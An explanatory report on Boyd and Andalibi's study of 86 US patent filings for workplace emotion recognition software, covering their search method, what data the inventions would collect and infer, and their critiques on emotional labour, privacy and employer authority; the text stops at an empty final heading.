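# Boyd and Andalibi's study of patents for emotion recognition at work

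## The study and how it was made

*Automated Emotion Recognition in the Workplace*, by Karen Boyd and Nazanin Andalibi, is a study of 86 US patent filings for software said to infer the emotions of workers and job candidates. It appeared in April 2023 in issue CSCW1 of the *Proceedings of the ACM on Human-Computer Interaction*. CSCW stands for computer-supported cooperative work, the study of how people use technology to work together. Boyd and Andalibi both worked at the University of Michigan when they did the research, and the US National Science Foundation funded it.

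Boyd and Andalibi wanted to know what data emotion recognition systems would take in, what the inventors claim to infer from it, and what the systems or their owners would then do. They used these details to reason about the consequences for workers. They use "target" for the person whose emotions the software infers, and "user" for whoever runs the system or acts on its output, usually an employer or a manager. In October 2021 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had asked the public about past, current and planned uses of biometric technology, including software that infers emotional states. Boyd and Andalibi offer their study to policymakers as evidence on the planned uses.

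### Software, emotions and emotional labour

To build most emotion recognition software, developers collect faces, recorded speech or written messages, people label each item with an emotion, and a program learns which patterns in the data go with which label. The program can then assign a label or a score to new data. For faces, it usually works from landmarks, points such as the corners of the mouth. Kaur, McDuff and colleagues (2022), in *I Didn't Know I Looked Angry*, describe its output as a set of probabilities for a few common emotions.

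One filing in the corpus describes software that rates call-centre staff during video calls. According to the patent's text, which the website TREA reproduces, the software finds the face in the video, locates its landmarks, fits a virtual mesh over them and tracks how the mesh deforms from frame to frame. It then compares the deformations with stored reference values for emotions such as happiness, anger or confusion, picks an emotion, and uses it to compute a "work quality parameter".

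The software measures movement, not what the person feels. People supplied the link from movement to emotion when they made the labels or the reference values. Developers usually test a system on examples held back from the same labelled collection, so the labels serve as ground truth, meaning the answers that count as correct. Boyd and Andalibi point out that a perfect accuracy score would mean that the program always agrees with its human labellers, who misread emotions themselves.

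Whether such labels can stand for feelings at all depends on what an emotion is, and psychologists disagree about that. The study names three accounts:

- Basic emotion theory, which comes out of an evolutionary approach, holds that there are six basic emotions: anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. Most emotion recognition software relies on it.
- Dimensional models place a state on scales instead of in categories. The usual scales are valence (how much someone likes or dislikes a stimulus) and arousal (how much it excites them), sometimes with dominance (how much control it exerts) as a third. Boyd and Andalibi file these models under the "appraisal approach".
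- Constructionists hold that an emotion takes shape from its social context and from the concepts through which people understand their own experience.

The choice matters for the software. If there are a few basic emotions with typical expressions, a face-reading program at least has something definite to detect. But if the constructionists are right, a scowl may be anger in one meeting and concentration in the next, and a program can't tell which from the scowl alone.

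The study also draws on sociologist Arlie Hochschild's concept of emotional labour, which means managing one's feelings, or the display of them, because the job requires it, as flight attendants, nurses and sales staff do. In surface acting, a worker changes only the expression, as when an annoyed agent keeps a friendly voice. In deep acting, the worker tries to change the feeling itself. Boyd and Andalibi cite research that links emotional labour to lower job satisfaction, more stress and more burnout, and finds that it is more common in service jobs and in jobs that Americans have traditionally regarded as women's work. Much of their later argument builds on the concern that software that supposedly detects workers' feelings could expose the difference between feeling and expression on which surface acting depends.

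### Why patents

Outsiders can rarely examine the emotion recognition tools that employers buy, and vendors' marketing leaves out most of what the tools collect. Patents are more informative because the law requires applicants to explain their inventions. An applicant to the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) has to argue that the invention is new, useful and non-obvious. Boyd and Andalibi were most interested in the argument for usefulness, in which inventors describe who would use the system, on whom, and for what purpose, alongside technical details of the data it would gather.

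Boyd and Andalibi preferred applications to granted patents because they wanted the whole range of uses that inventors imagine, whether or not the patent office approves them. *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary* (2024), a later study by Karizat, Vinson and colleagues, including Andalibi, adds the practical reason that the field is young, so there are many more applications than grants.

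Patent filings have inherent limits as evidence. Karizat and colleagues note that US law does not require applicants to prove that an invention works as described, foresee every use of it, or discuss its harms. So "useful" in a filing is the applicant's assertion, and an inventor's silence about harm is weak evidence of indifference. Applicants also have a legal motive to write broadly, since each extra data source or setting they list may widen what the patent protects. An inventor may therefore mention a use to gain broader protection without planning to pursue it. Boyd and Andalibi accept much of this. They cite Joseph Turow's book *The Voice Catchers* for the view that one application tells little about actual intentions, while the trend across many can indicate where an industry is heading. *Workplace mood monitoring tech may not be something to smile about* (Irish Times, 2026) similarly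 notes that companies never commercialise most patents, but that patents are a record of ideas.

To work out how the patented ideas could affect workers, Boyd and Andalibi use what Casey Fiesler, who studies technology ethics at the University of Colorado Boulder, calls ethical speculation. This is reasoning about the harms a technology could cause before anyone uses it, so that designers or regulators can prevent them. Fiesler's essay *Innovating Like an Optimist, Preparing Like a Pessimist* (2021) compares the skill to the issue-spotting taught in law schools. Law students search a set of facts for possible legal problems, and designers can search a product description for possible harms. In the University of Colorado Boulder's interview *Intervention! How Ethical Speculation Could Prevent Future Tech Trouble*, Fiesler argues for speculating early because companies that put off ethical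 questions until after release build up an "ethical debt" and deal with it only after the harm has happened.

Fiesler reports hearing scientists object that nobody knows what will go wrong. In an article for How We Get To Next, Fiesler calls this a fair point, and also the reason to practise speculation. *Run Wild a Little With Your Imagination* (Klassen and Fiesler, 2022) is a study of teachers who have students invent episodes of the dystopian television series *Black Mirror*. Klassen and Fiesler treat speculation as a way to reduce uncertainty about outcomes. They expect students to think through the possibilities, not to predict the future.

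Boyd and Andalibi likewise say they are not forecasting. They conclude that if an employer installed a system and used it as described, a particular harm could follow. They don't estimate how likely that use is or how large the harm would be. Their method is also one-sided by design, because they use it to look for what could go wrong. Someone who speculated as freely about benefits would produce a different list from the same filings. The filings do limit the speculation, because it has to start from the specific inputs, outputs and uses that applicants described.

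### From 1,163 documents to 86

Boyd and Andalibi ran their search in December 2020 on InnovationQ Plus, a patent database, with advice from a patent librarian. They limited it to US filings so that the documents would be comparable. They first tried to search for workplace inventions directly, using keywords or the subject codes that patent offices attach to filings, but neither was consistent enough. The librarian said this was because applicants want their claims to be as broad as possible and so favour general codes.

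Boyd and Andalibi searched broadly, then narrowed the results by reading them. A filing needed at least one code beginning with G06, the class for computing, calculating and counting, which picked out automated systems. Its abstract also had to contain "emotion", "mood", a phrase such as "affect recognition", or one of several terms from psychiatry, such as "mental illness" and "digital phenotyping". They tried "affect" on its own but left it out because it is also an ordinary verb, and one of the top results was a filing about refrigeration.

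The query returned 1,163 documents. Boyd and Andalibi excluded 284 that did not describe software detecting or analysing a person's emotion, which left 879. Some of the excluded documents described robots that only produce synthetic emotions, and others described tools that let people choose and send a mood themselves. Boyd and Andalibi kept documents about systems that took in self-reported moods if software then analysed the reports.

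Boyd and Andalibi next looked for filings about the workplace. They read each abstract and introduction, then searched the full text for words such as "employee", "supervisor", "interview" and "company". They typed a space before "work" so that the search would find "worker" but not "network". Whenever they found a new keyword, they rechecked the filings they had already judged. Filings on vehicles and chat systems needed their own keywords. Most vehicle filings concern private cars, so they searched for "freight", "truck", "bus" and similar words to find those about people who drive for a living. Inventors of customer-service software mostly present it as a way to monitor customers, but often include features that also monitor the agent, whom they call a "representative" or "CSR". When a filing was so general that no keyword matched, Boyd and Andalibi looked for words that introduce an example,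 such as "scenario" or "embodiment", and kept the filing if the example was a workplace. They kept 86 of the 879 filings, about one in ten.

They then read all 86 in full and marked the passages on four topics: input data, training data, output, and the actions that follow from the output. Boyd did the first round of coding alone. The two met weekly to discuss and refine the codes, then divided each topic into subcodes, such as text, speech and facial images for input data. Both have formal training in computer science, which helps because applicants sometimes make these documents hard to read on purpose. They don't report how often two independent readers would have coded a passage the same way. This is common in interpretive research, but it means that the counts depend largely on Boyd's reading, which the two checked in their discussions.

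### Who filed, and for which jobs

The filing dates run from 1998 to 2020 and rise markedly in number in the later years. Boyd and Andalibi suggest that cheaper computing and openly available training datasets may explain the increase. The USPTO began publishing pending applications only in March 2001, so an unsuccessful application from the late 1990s would normally have left no public record. Karizat and colleagues say that publication can take up to 18 months, so a search in December 2020 must have missed some applications filed from mid-2019 on.

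Some figures in the study's text differ from those in its tables. The text gives 64 different assignees (the owners of the filings) and 140 filings from Japan, although the corpus contains only 86 filings. The appendix lists 58 assignees and 14 Japanese filings, and that list adds up to 86, so "140" looks like a typo. There are smaller mismatches in the counts of data types. This report uses the tables' figures where the two differ.

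In the appendix, 53 filings belong to American assignees, 14 to Japanese ones and three to South Korean ones. No other country has more than two. IBM has 16, nearly a fifth of the corpus. Samsung and Sony have three each, and 46 of the 58 assignees have just one. IBM received more US patents than anyone else in each year of the 2010s, so its share may reflect how much it patents in general more than any particular interest in workers' emotions. The assignees with one filing include JPMorgan Chase, Best Buy, Johnson & Johnson and the payroll company Automatic Data Processing, as well as two universities and three individuals.

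Inventors name customer service most often, in 15 filings, followed by office work in eight, social media work and healthcare in five each, and retail, driving and the military in four each. But 20 filings name no industry or job, and another 32 contain clauses that extend the invention beyond the job they describe. Most inventors meant their systems to cover all of a person's working time, while seven filings concern meetings and 11 concern job interviews.

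### What the corpus can support

Boyd and Andalibi included filings that mentioned the workplace only as a brief example, because they wanted to see how inventors imagine the technology, and even a passing example shows this. The 86 filings therefore include inventions made mainly for other markets, and their number does not measure how many employers use emotion recognition. The search may also have missed relevant filings, since an inventor who builds on existing emotion recognition may not mention emotion in the abstract.

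The 86 filings also do not amount to 86 separate inventions. For example, Boyd and Andalibi open by quoting the call-centre filing, which is titled *Emotion recognition for workforce analytics*. The patent-data company RPX has records of a published application and two granted patents under that title, and The Daily Upside (2024) reported another application with the same title from the social media company Snap. The appendix lists one Snap filing, so Boyd and Andalibi seem to have counted this invention once, but they state no rule for counting related filings.

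Some of the documents are granted patents, although Boyd and Andalibi call them all applications and contrast them with granted patents. The call-centre filing, for example, is numbered US10496947B1, and USPTO uses the code B1 for a granted patent that it had not previously published as an application. More than twenty of the other documents they cite also have numbers from the series for granted patents. Examiners had therefore accepted some of the inventions as new, useful and non-obvious, and had rejected or not yet ruled on others. This matters little for a reading of what inventors intend, because the description in a granted patent is still the inventor's own text, but it weakens the claim to have looked at ideas before the patent office filtered them. USPTO also restarts the numbering of published applications every year, and Boyd and Andalibi cite them without the year, so a number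 such as 0095148 does not identify a document by itself.

Boyd and Andalibi acknowledge several limits. Their search would miss tools that inventors described in general terms or designed for private use, but that employers may adopt, for example by requiring staff to use a personal mood tracker and hand over the data. Patents are legal documents and may not match how engineers think about a product or how a company sells it. Most importantly, harm and benefit depend on how a tool is used, and patent filings provide no concrete evidence of use. Boyd and Andalibi say that their claims about emotional labour need interviews or fieldwork with workers subject to such systems.

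A 2024 study by Karizat and colleagues also used this method, starting from the same 1,163 search results and 879 filings. They sorted the filings by field of use and kept 58 that concern monitoring or detecting emotions and mental health conditions. They asked which problems inventors say the technology solves, and for whom, a slightly different question from Boyd and Andalibi's. Two of them coded 20 excerpts to build a shared codebook before one coded the rest, which makes the procedure somewhat easier to check. They are also more explicit about the limits of their corpus, which they call a snapshot that gives only a partial view of what inventors imagine. Agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation, because both draw on one search and lack any filing that its keywords missed in December 2020.

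## What the inventors propose and why

The inventors assume that workers' emotions affect their work and that managers notice little of what workers feel. An irritated agent can lose a customer, a sleepy driver can crash, and someone in distress may tell nobody. Software that detected these states early would give someone a chance to act. Boyd and Andalibi accept part of this, since they cite research linking emotions to job performance, decision-making, teamwork and staff turnover. According to Andalibi's summary of the study in The Conversation, applicants claim that the technology would support workers' wellbeing, make workplaces safer, raise productivity, and help with decisions about promotions, firings and tasks.

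### The inventors' case

The commercial argument is clearest in customer service. The Daily Upside quotes Snap's inventors as writing that contact centres want staff to stay positive with customers, so employers may want to check employees' emotional status regularly. The patent database PatSnap summarises the problems the invention should solve as negative feedback, lost clients and lower revenue. Software could score every call, not just the few a supervisor can listen to each day.

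Safety is probably the inventors' strongest argument. The systems would detect drowsiness, among other states, and four filings concern people who drive for a living. Drivers may not notice that they are falling asleep, and they have at least as much to gain from a warning as their employer does. An alarm is also useful without anyone judging the driver's attitude. *Personalization according to mood* (Li, Meuninck and colleagues, 2019), a patent owned by the telecoms company AT&T, extends the idea to machinery. A car could limit its engine when the driver seemed excited enough to speed, and assembly-line equipment could take precautions suited to the operator's mood.

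Some inventions would help workers more directly. Filing 0323013 describes software that suggests changes of tone in work emails. The inventors of 9418390 would monitor how employees react to company policies and events. Managers could then learn that a policy was making people miserable before anyone complained. Three filings cover diagnosing the people being monitored or referring them to clinicians.

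Several applicants also describe their estimates as objective or unbiased, or as a way to avoid human bias. The argument has some force, because managers have favourites and people often misread each other, whereas a program applies the same procedure to everybody. But that procedure can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, which is one of Boyd and Andalibi's main objections. The inventors of 10417484, a system for detecting criminal intent, make the strongest claim, writing that their software "eliminates the need for human intervention in determining intent of the subject".

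The most ambitious benefit the inventors claim is insight that a human observer would miss. In *Estimating Experienced Emotions*, a patent application for the Japanese technology company Fujitsu, Malur Srinivasan and Chander (2019) point out that social norms lead people to express emotions they don't feel. A counsellor texting with someone may read anger where the person feels fear, and would benefit from knowing about the fear.

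### What the systems would collect

Boyd and Andalibi counted the types of input data in the 86 filings. The table lists the main types, and a filing can appear in several rows.

| Input | Filings | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 40 | 47% | Emails, social media posts, transcribed speech |
| Speech | 37 | 43% | Words, tone, speed |
| Facial images | 25 | 29% | Expressions |
| Non-facial biometrics | 25 | 29% | Heart rate, skin temperature |
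| Physical activity | 21 | 24% | Posture, gestures, movement |
| Video | 19 | 22% | Recordings of people's activity |
| Computer behaviour | 13 | 15% | Keystrokes, mouse movements |
| Self-report | 6 | 7% | Answers to questions about feelings |

Few of the inventors propose asking workers how they feel. Fewer than a third of the patent filings involve reading faces, so a rule that covered only face-reading would not apply to most of these designs.

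Most filings (49) combine two or more types of data. This is sensible because a raised heart rate may come from stress or from climbing stairs, and a second signal can help to tell which. Some filings use odder inputs, such as the weather or the recent results of the target's favourite sports team, presumably for the same reason. Other inventors want signals that people can't easily control. In 0050837 the inventors propose to measure haemoglobin concentration from images of the face, and claim that it will reveal the "more than 90%" of emotions that people feel but don't show. They do not address whether a camera can measure haemoglobin reliably in different settings, or whether haemoglobin indicates what someone feels.

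Filing 0350801 has the longest list of data sources. The inventors first describe using speech, computer behaviour, posture and biometrics to detect the "comprehensive state" of workers, interviewees and customers. Later they add social media, finances, purchases, location history, medical data, family information, social connections, criminal history and academic records. The list ends with "any other data generated and/or consumed by the subject".

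### Why the lists are long and the training data vague

The structure of a US patent gives applicants much of their legal motive to write broadly. A patent has a description, which explains the invention and its possible uses, and numbered claims, which define what others may not make, use or sell without permission. Applicants cannot add new matter to the description after filing, so it is safer to mention every conceivable data source at the start and decide later which ones to claim. Boyd and Andalibi found long lists of data sources in 18 filings. They suggest that applicants may also want to keep rivals from using a data source, or to hide their real intentions.

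The patents use standard wording to keep their scope open. Li and colleagues state that their text covers equivalents of the invention, including "equivalents developed in the future". The counts of data inputs therefore show which data inventors want to keep available. They are weaker evidence of what a finished product would collect, particularly for rare inputs such as criminal history and family information, which each appear in two filings.

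Applicants are much less forthcoming about training data, the labelled examples from which a system learns. In 41 filings they do not describe it at all, and in another 17 they describe it only in general terms, such as "a historical emotion transcript database". So in about two-thirds of the corpus, a reader cannot tell whose faces, voices or messages the software would learn from, or who would decide what counts as anger. Applicants have ordinary commercial reasons for this too, since a good dataset is expensive, a precise description would help competitors, and developers want to be free to change the data as they go. The inventors in filing 0068994 are unusually open, writing that some versions would give clinical data more weight than self-reports and that others would do the reverse.

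Of the remaining filings, nine mention data from real-world use, and two describe provoking emotions in human subjects and measuring the reactions. Labels come from unspecified human annotators in nine filings and from the system's own users in seven. In filing 10803255, the "system owner", whom Boyd and Andalibi take to be the worker's manager, marks interactions as a problem or not, so the software learns the manager's idea of a problem.

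The inventors of 0095148 instead have writers label their own text, because "the author may be the only individual who truly knows" which emotion it expresses. They add that writers have little reason to lie on a forum for people with similar stories. That may be true there, but an employee whose boss could see the labels would have an obvious reason to lie.

Some systems would also keep learning while in use. To guard against intruders, the software in 0036665 checks whether a social media post resembles the account holder's usual emotional tone. If it does, the software publishes the post and adds it to the profile for later comparisons. Because the software learns only from posts it has accepted, a genuine change in someone's tone might never enter the profile.

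### What the software would infer

Inventors most often call the output "emotion" (52 filings) or "mood" (15), and less often "sentiment" (eight), "tone" (seven) or "stress" (four). In 27 filings the system would detect states the inventors think relevant, such as nervousness, sobriety or concentration. Nine filings are about spotting anomalies, including two about detecting lies, and five are about inferring personality. Only six would show the user how certain the estimate is.

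The lists of emotions have between three and 22 entries, and most match no psychological theory. Fujitsu's inventors use five of the six standard emotions in basic emotion theory (happiness, sadness, anger, fear and surprise), leave out disgust, and add worry and trouble. Seventeen filings describe scores, some of which measure things the inventors made up. The system in 10755712, for example, would produce separate scores for voice empathy, keyword empathy and facial empathy, plus one for "overall empathy confidence".

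Some systems detect only signs of trouble. Two (9672825 and 10595764) detect only anger, 0285700 detects conflict, and 9105042 tracks negative emotion. That may be enough for an employer who wants to step in when a call goes wrong, but these tools would record a worker's bad moments and miss the good ones. Boyd and Andalibi found no system that detected only success.

Most applicants treat the data as a direct sign of what the target feels. Boyd and Andalibi single out patent 10410655 as an exception, because its inventors estimate "expressed" and "experienced" emotions separately. The passage they quote from this patent also appears in the Fujitsu application, which describes the method in enough detail to follow.

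The software first compares a person's words with a vocabulary for each emotion. "I am angry with my friend" counts towards anger. This gives a probability for each expressed emotion. The software also needs a set of conditional probabilities, such as the chance that someone who feels fear will express anger. It then looks for the mix of experienced emotions that would best account for the expressed ones. With only two emotions, the equation for anger is:

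P(expresses anger) = P(expresses anger if angry) × P(angry) + P(expresses anger if afraid) × P(afraid)

As an invented example, suppose the messages express 60% anger and 40% fear, angry people express anger 70% of the time, and frightened people express anger 55% of the time. Solving the equation gives a 33% probability that the person is angry and a 67% probability that the person is afraid. The software would report fear, although the messages mostly expressed anger. If frightened people expressed anger only 45% of the time, the probability of anger would be 60%, and the software would report anger.

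Much therefore depends on the conditional probabilities. In the version that Malur Srinivasan and Chander spell out in their claims, these come from "sentiment embeddings", strings of numbers that represent the meaning of words. The software measures how similar two emotions are in this representation and rescales the result into a probability. One would expect the probabilities to come from a study of what people felt and what they then wrote. It is hard to see why the similarity of two emotion words would indicate how often frightened people sound angry.

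The suggested uses vary just as widely. In the first claim, the software selects a medication and notifies the person's health professional when the two estimates differ. Elsewhere, Malur Srinivasan and Chander list counselling, coaching, finding products the person might buy, and deciding "whether to hire the user".

### What would happen next

The most common action, producing a report or a visualisation, is fairly mild and appears in 36 filings. In 24, the system would make recommendations to the target. In 19, employers would use the output to evaluate performance, and in ten the software would manage tasks or determine whether someone was available for a meeting. Seven systems are meant to change the target's mood and six to motivate the target. Eight could trigger security protocols, and two could contact the authorities.

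Boyd and Andalibi judged that 23 of the 86 filings, or 27%, describe actions that could directly affect someone's employment. These include the 19 filings on performance evaluation, the eight on security, the two on contacting authorities and six in which a supervisor would intervene. Some filings describe several such actions, so these numbers add up to more than 23. Eight of the performance evaluations would use a single source of data, such as facial expressions or recorded phone calls.

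The figure of 23 depends on what inventors chose to mention. A manager could also fire someone because of a report from one of the other 63 systems, and an employer might use one of the 23 only for training. The published breakdown also does not include hiring, although 11 filings concern job interviews.

### Four systems from data to consequence

Snap's *Emotion recognition for workforce analytics* (10496947) is the most explicit about jobs. The system would turn facial images, gestures, speech and biometrics into "work quality parameters" such as tiredness, stress, anger, disrespect and a negative attitude to work. A server would store the results for employees or the employer to look at. The inventors write that an employer can use the results for "laying-off underperforming employees" and for promoting those with a positive attitude towards customers.

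The legal claims are narrower. In RPX's copy of the patent, the independent claims, which stand by themselves and set the patent's outer limits, cover only the steps from the video stream to the work quality parameter. Layoffs and promotions are the inventors' examples of how that score could be used. This makes little practical difference to a worker, since an employer who has the score can act on it without anything further from Snap.

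The gap between description and claims is much wider in AT&T's patent (10187254). Li and colleagues would predict a phone user's mood from the films, music and web pages the user requests, as well as keystrokes, messages, social media posts, medical records, and data from cameras and other sensors. The phone might then change its colours, suggest words that match the mood or rearrange the calendar. In a rare example of emotion recognition applied to a supervisor, the phone moves up a reminder to ask for a pay rise when the user's supervisor is in a good mood.

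The software could also look up whom to contact about each mood. It might alert police, medical personnel or therapists to moods "indicating emotional concern". The inventors give suicidal, riotous and murderous moods as examples. They don't explain how the software would distinguish a murderous mood from an angry one, or how police should respond to an alert.

None of the patent's 18 claims mentions the police. The main claims describe a phone that infers from a user's typing that they are distressed, then texts a friend. If moods are scored from 1 to 10 and the threshold is 4, a user at 2 is two points below the threshold, so the software looks for friends two points above it, at 6, and chooses one based on how often they are in touch with the user. The alarming passage about the police also concerns phone users in general, and workplaces are a minor part of the patent. The passage shows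 the range of responses the inventors considered useful, but it is weak evidence that AT&T planned to report employees to the police.

The factory system in 0120219 seems much gentler. It would use facial images to assess the emotions of workers on the factory floor, and play music or video to "calm or settle" anyone it judged to be angry. Boyd and Andalibi's description doesn't mention a score for a manager. If the judgement is right, an upset person near machinery may calm down, which would also be good for safety. If it is wrong, the system interrupts the worker needlessly, and a worker whose face it regularly misreads would be interrupted all day.

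Filing 0160356 describes a system for call routing, the way a call centre decides which agent gets which caller. The system would use estimated emotions to evaluate agents' skills, store the results in a database and consult it when a new call came in. An agent rated as good with angry callers would get more of them. The idea is attractive for both the business and the caller.

Routing angry callers to the agents with the best record of handling them creates a feedback loop. Suppose ten agents take ten calls each, and 20 of the 100 callers are angry. If the system assigns calls at random, each agent gets about two angry callers. If it sends all the angry callers to the two agents with the best record, those two take only angry calls. They are also the only agents who can demonstrate the skill again and improve their records. Boyd and Andalibi cite research that links dealing with angry customers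 to exhaustion and burnout among call-centre workers, and conclude that the loop could wear out the agents the system rates as best at the job.

This would eventually hurt the employer too. *Call-Center Staff Scheduling Considering Performance Evolution under Emotional Stress* (2025) presents a scheduling model in which an agent's performance depends on emotional state as well as skill, and notes that existing scheduling methods commonly neglect the effect of stress. The model is meant to improve customer service, so there is a business reason as well as a humane one to spare the best agents. A router could limit how many angry callers each agent receives, or use signs of strain in the agent's voice to schedule a break. Boyd and Andalibi found no such concern for the agent in 0160356.

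## Boyd and Andalibi's case against the proposals

Boyd and Andalibi argue that the designs rest on poor assumptions, and that the systems would harm workers even if they worked. Making the systems more accurate would therefore answer only part of their case. Andalibi combines the two points in her Conversation article, *Emotion-tracking AI on the job* (2024). She argues that workers lose privacy and do more emotional labour if the software measures what its makers claim, and are subject to a program that their employer wrongly trusts if it doesn't.

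### The assumptions and the yardsticks

Most applicants assume that a face, a voice or a message shows what a person feels. In *Guidelines for Assessing and Minimizing Risks of Emotion Recognition Applications* (2021), Hernandez, Lovejoy and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of the tennis player Serena Williams. A program given only her face, with the mouth stretched and the nose wrinkled, will probably label her expression as anger. Given the wider picture, in which she pumps her fist after a win, it will probably label the expression as excitement. Confirming either label would require asking her how she felt, and even her answer might depend on her memory or on the wording of the question.

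Many applicants also treat the estimate as ground truth, so that a manager or a security system can act on it directly. Many offer one design for every setting. Boyd and Andalibi mention a technology that its inventors would use unchanged between parents and children, teachers and students, and supervisors and workers. A mood estimate that helps a parent comfort a child could lead a supervisor to deny a worker a promotion.

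Boyd and Andalibi judge the designs against two sets of ethical guidelines. One is a list of 12 that Hernandez and colleagues propose. Most of its authors worked at Microsoft, and they include Rosalind Picard, who founded the research field behind emotion recognition, so these guidelines come from people who want the technology to succeed. The table compares the 12 guidelines with what Boyd and Andalibi report.

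| Area | What the guidelines ask of developers | What Boyd and Andalibi found |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Don't treat predictions as ground truth; describe the system in specific terms; be open about its purpose and limits | Many applicants treat estimates as fact |
| Consent | Let people opt in before any measurement; make sure they understand how their data will be used; let them refuse without losing opportunities | Applicants seldom mention power relations |
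| Calibration | Use representative training data; account for differences between people; let people customise the system through feedback | 41 filings don't describe the training data; some let targets correct the output |
| Contingency | Let people delete their data; give them a channel for complaints; detect data unlike the training data | Applicants rarely offer targets any recourse |

The other yardstick is Mohammad's (2021) *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis*, a list of fifty considerations. Mohammad's central rule is that developers should not claim to determine someone's emotional state from their words, face or walk. At best, a system estimates what the person is trying to convey, or how others perceive it. Mohammad also advises against fully automated decisions, but thinks limited emotion recognition can be useful, much as machine translation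 is useful although the machine doesn't understand the language. Mohammad sees little credible evidence that faces reveal feelings, but a good deal that language reveals something about them, and text is the most common input in the corpus.

Boyd and Andalibi conclude that the filings often break three rules: inventors treat predictions as truth, claim to measure internal states, and give targets no chance to correct or contest the results. They don't score each filing against each guideline, so they give no figure for how often this happens. All the filings date from 2020 or earlier, before either set of guidelines appeared, so the inventors can't have ignored the guidelines. Patent applicants also have little reason to describe a consent form. The finding about treating predictions as truth is the firmest, because it rests on what inventors wrote about using the estimates rather than on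 what they left out.

Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that not every guideline suits every context. They also admit that free choice is hard to guarantee where power is unequal, and give the automatic selection of job candidates as an example. A hiring tool could therefore meet the other 11 guidelines and still fail the one on free choice.

### Extra emotional labour

Boyd and Andalibi's argument about emotional labour has three premises and a conclusion:

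1. Many workers already have to show some feelings and hide others to satisfy managers and customers.
2. Emotion recognition would add a second judge, whose output could affect their jobs.
3. The software will not always interpret an expression as a person would.
4. Workers would therefore have to find a manner that satisfies both, which is additional work.

For example, an agent might share a customer's frustration to show sympathy. The customer is pleased, but software that detects negative emotion may record the agent's response as a fault.

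Boyd and Andalibi add that the more often the software misreads a group, the more its members may have to change their natural manner to get an acceptable score. They cite research in which such systems performed worse on women and on people with dark skin. They also expect the software to create more work for autistic employees, and say it may be biased against people whose disabilities affect how they move.

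This step seems right for consistent errors but not for random ones. If the software labels a worker angry whenever the worker isn't smiling, the worker can learn to smile. Workers can't learn how to prevent random errors, so the main harm is the unfair score, although they may still waste a lot of effort trying to avoid it.

Workers would still have to do emotional labour even if the software made no errors. Software can monitor agents when no customer or supervisor is nearby, so they could no longer stop acting cheerful between calls. If the software could detect what workers actually felt, surface acting would no longer be enough, and they would have to change the feelings themselves. Both effects depend on workers knowing or suspecting that the software is running.

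Boyd and Andalibi also consider what could happen in the factory that plays calming music if the software kept wrongly labelling a Black worker as angry. The interruptions would disturb the work and cause stress. Co-workers might notice who kept triggering the music, which could reinforce a racist stereotype. Eventually the music might make the worker angry, and the label would then be correct only because earlier false labels had caused the anger.

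Boyd and Andalibi doubt that surveillance alone would raise anyone's pay. They take seriously the idea that records of emotional labour could help workers demand pay for it, and note that low-wage workers have documented their work to fight wage theft. But employers may already see emotional labour as part of the job, and the software as a way to measure it. Boyd and Andalibi expect that without an organised argument about the costs, workers will get more duties and no more money.

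This answer is persuasive as long as the employer controls the records. A union with access to them might do better. But the most useful evidence for a pay claim may not require software that infers workers' feelings. A count of the angry callers each agent handled would show who had the hardest shifts.

### Privacy

People generally expect others to see their expressions but not the feelings behind them. At work, they rely on this to be polite, to protect themselves and, for some people with mental illnesses, to manage their condition. If software can detect those feelings, an employer who installs it will learn things that workers had kept private, including feelings unrelated to work.

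Boyd and Andalibi give the example of an employee who is annoyed with a supervisor but hides it and does the job well, so nothing needs fixing. If software reports the annoyance, the supervisor learns of it but may be unable to do anything, perhaps because the cause is someone's personality. The report has then damaged a working relationship that the employee was protecting by being tactful.

Many countries, including the US, have special protections for information about workers' medical conditions. A system that tracks mood all day might reveal symptoms of a condition that the worker never disclosed, which could let the employer get around those protections without asking a medical question.

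Boyd and Andalibi use Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity to explain why this is a breach of privacy. On this theory, privacy depends on whether information moves in ways that fit the norms of the setting it came from. A patient who tells a doctor about panic attacks has not given up their privacy, but passing that information to the patient's manager would break the norms of the consulting room. By this standard, a design that ignores its setting is a privacy problem even if every reading is accurate.

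Boyd and Andalibi also place the filings in a larger pattern called data colonialism, in which powerful institutions create data about people and claim to own it. The term comes from *Data Colonialism Through Accumulation by Dispossession* (2015), in which Thatcher, O'Sullivan and Mahmoudi argue that the unequal capture of data turns everyday life into a commodity. They present it as a metaphor. It draws attention to who profits from the data, but the case against any particular system doesn't depend on accepting it.

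The argument about hidden feelings applies mainly to systems that detect emotions accurately. But a false report can do similar damage, since an employer who wrongly concludes that someone is depressed may treat them as if they were. And collecting heart rates and private messages is intrusive whether or not the software can infer anything from them.

Developers might be able to reduce errors by giving the software more context, as the pictures of Williams suggest. Boyd and Andalibi accept that context could prevent some inappropriate actions, but they argue that it also means collecting more data about the worker, and that combining datasets can reveal things nobody expected. They also cite the workplace study by Kaur and colleagues, in which context didn't fix the accuracy problem. Mohammad likewise says that context can do harm as well as good.

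This is a good answer for medical records, finances or family information, but a weaker one for facts the employer already has, such as whether an agent has just spent twenty minutes with an abusive caller. A developer could use those facts without learning anything new about the agent's private life.

### Blurred boundaries

An employer has authority over only part of a worker's life, and laptops and phones have already weakened the boundaries of place and time that limit it. Boyd and Andalibi see another boundary between the expression a worker owes the employer and the feelings that remain the worker's own. If an employer scores feelings and bases pay or promotion on the score, workers will come under pressure to have the right feelings and will lose control of something that had been theirs.

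This objection is about authority, so it applies even to workers who comply easily. Boyd and Andalibi concede that workers seem to feel less stress when their feelings match their expressions. Someone who came to enjoy the job might therefore be happier, but the employer would still have gained influence over that person's inner life. The employer can gain this influence even if the software doesn't work, as long as workers believe it does.

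Some inventors would give workers a choice by letting them edit the inferred emotions, change the settings or intervene before the system acts. Boyd and Andalibi reply that a supervisor could forbid workers to use these controls. Workers might also avoid using them for fear of seeming to have something to hide. And someone who needs the wage for food and rent can't freely refuse. One worker in a later survey by Andalibi and colleagues called consent in this situation "largely illusory".

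Boyd and Andalibi are right that an opt-out button gives little protection by itself, though a worker with a strong union or scarce skills can refuse more safely than a new hire in a call centre. It also matters who receives the data. Hernandez and colleagues recommend treating emotional data as private by default, and suggest that a car's safety system report "closed eyes" instead of "drowsiness". An alarm that only the driver hears, and that keeps no record of the driver's state for the employer, would keep most of the safety benefit.

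### Failures that nobody notices

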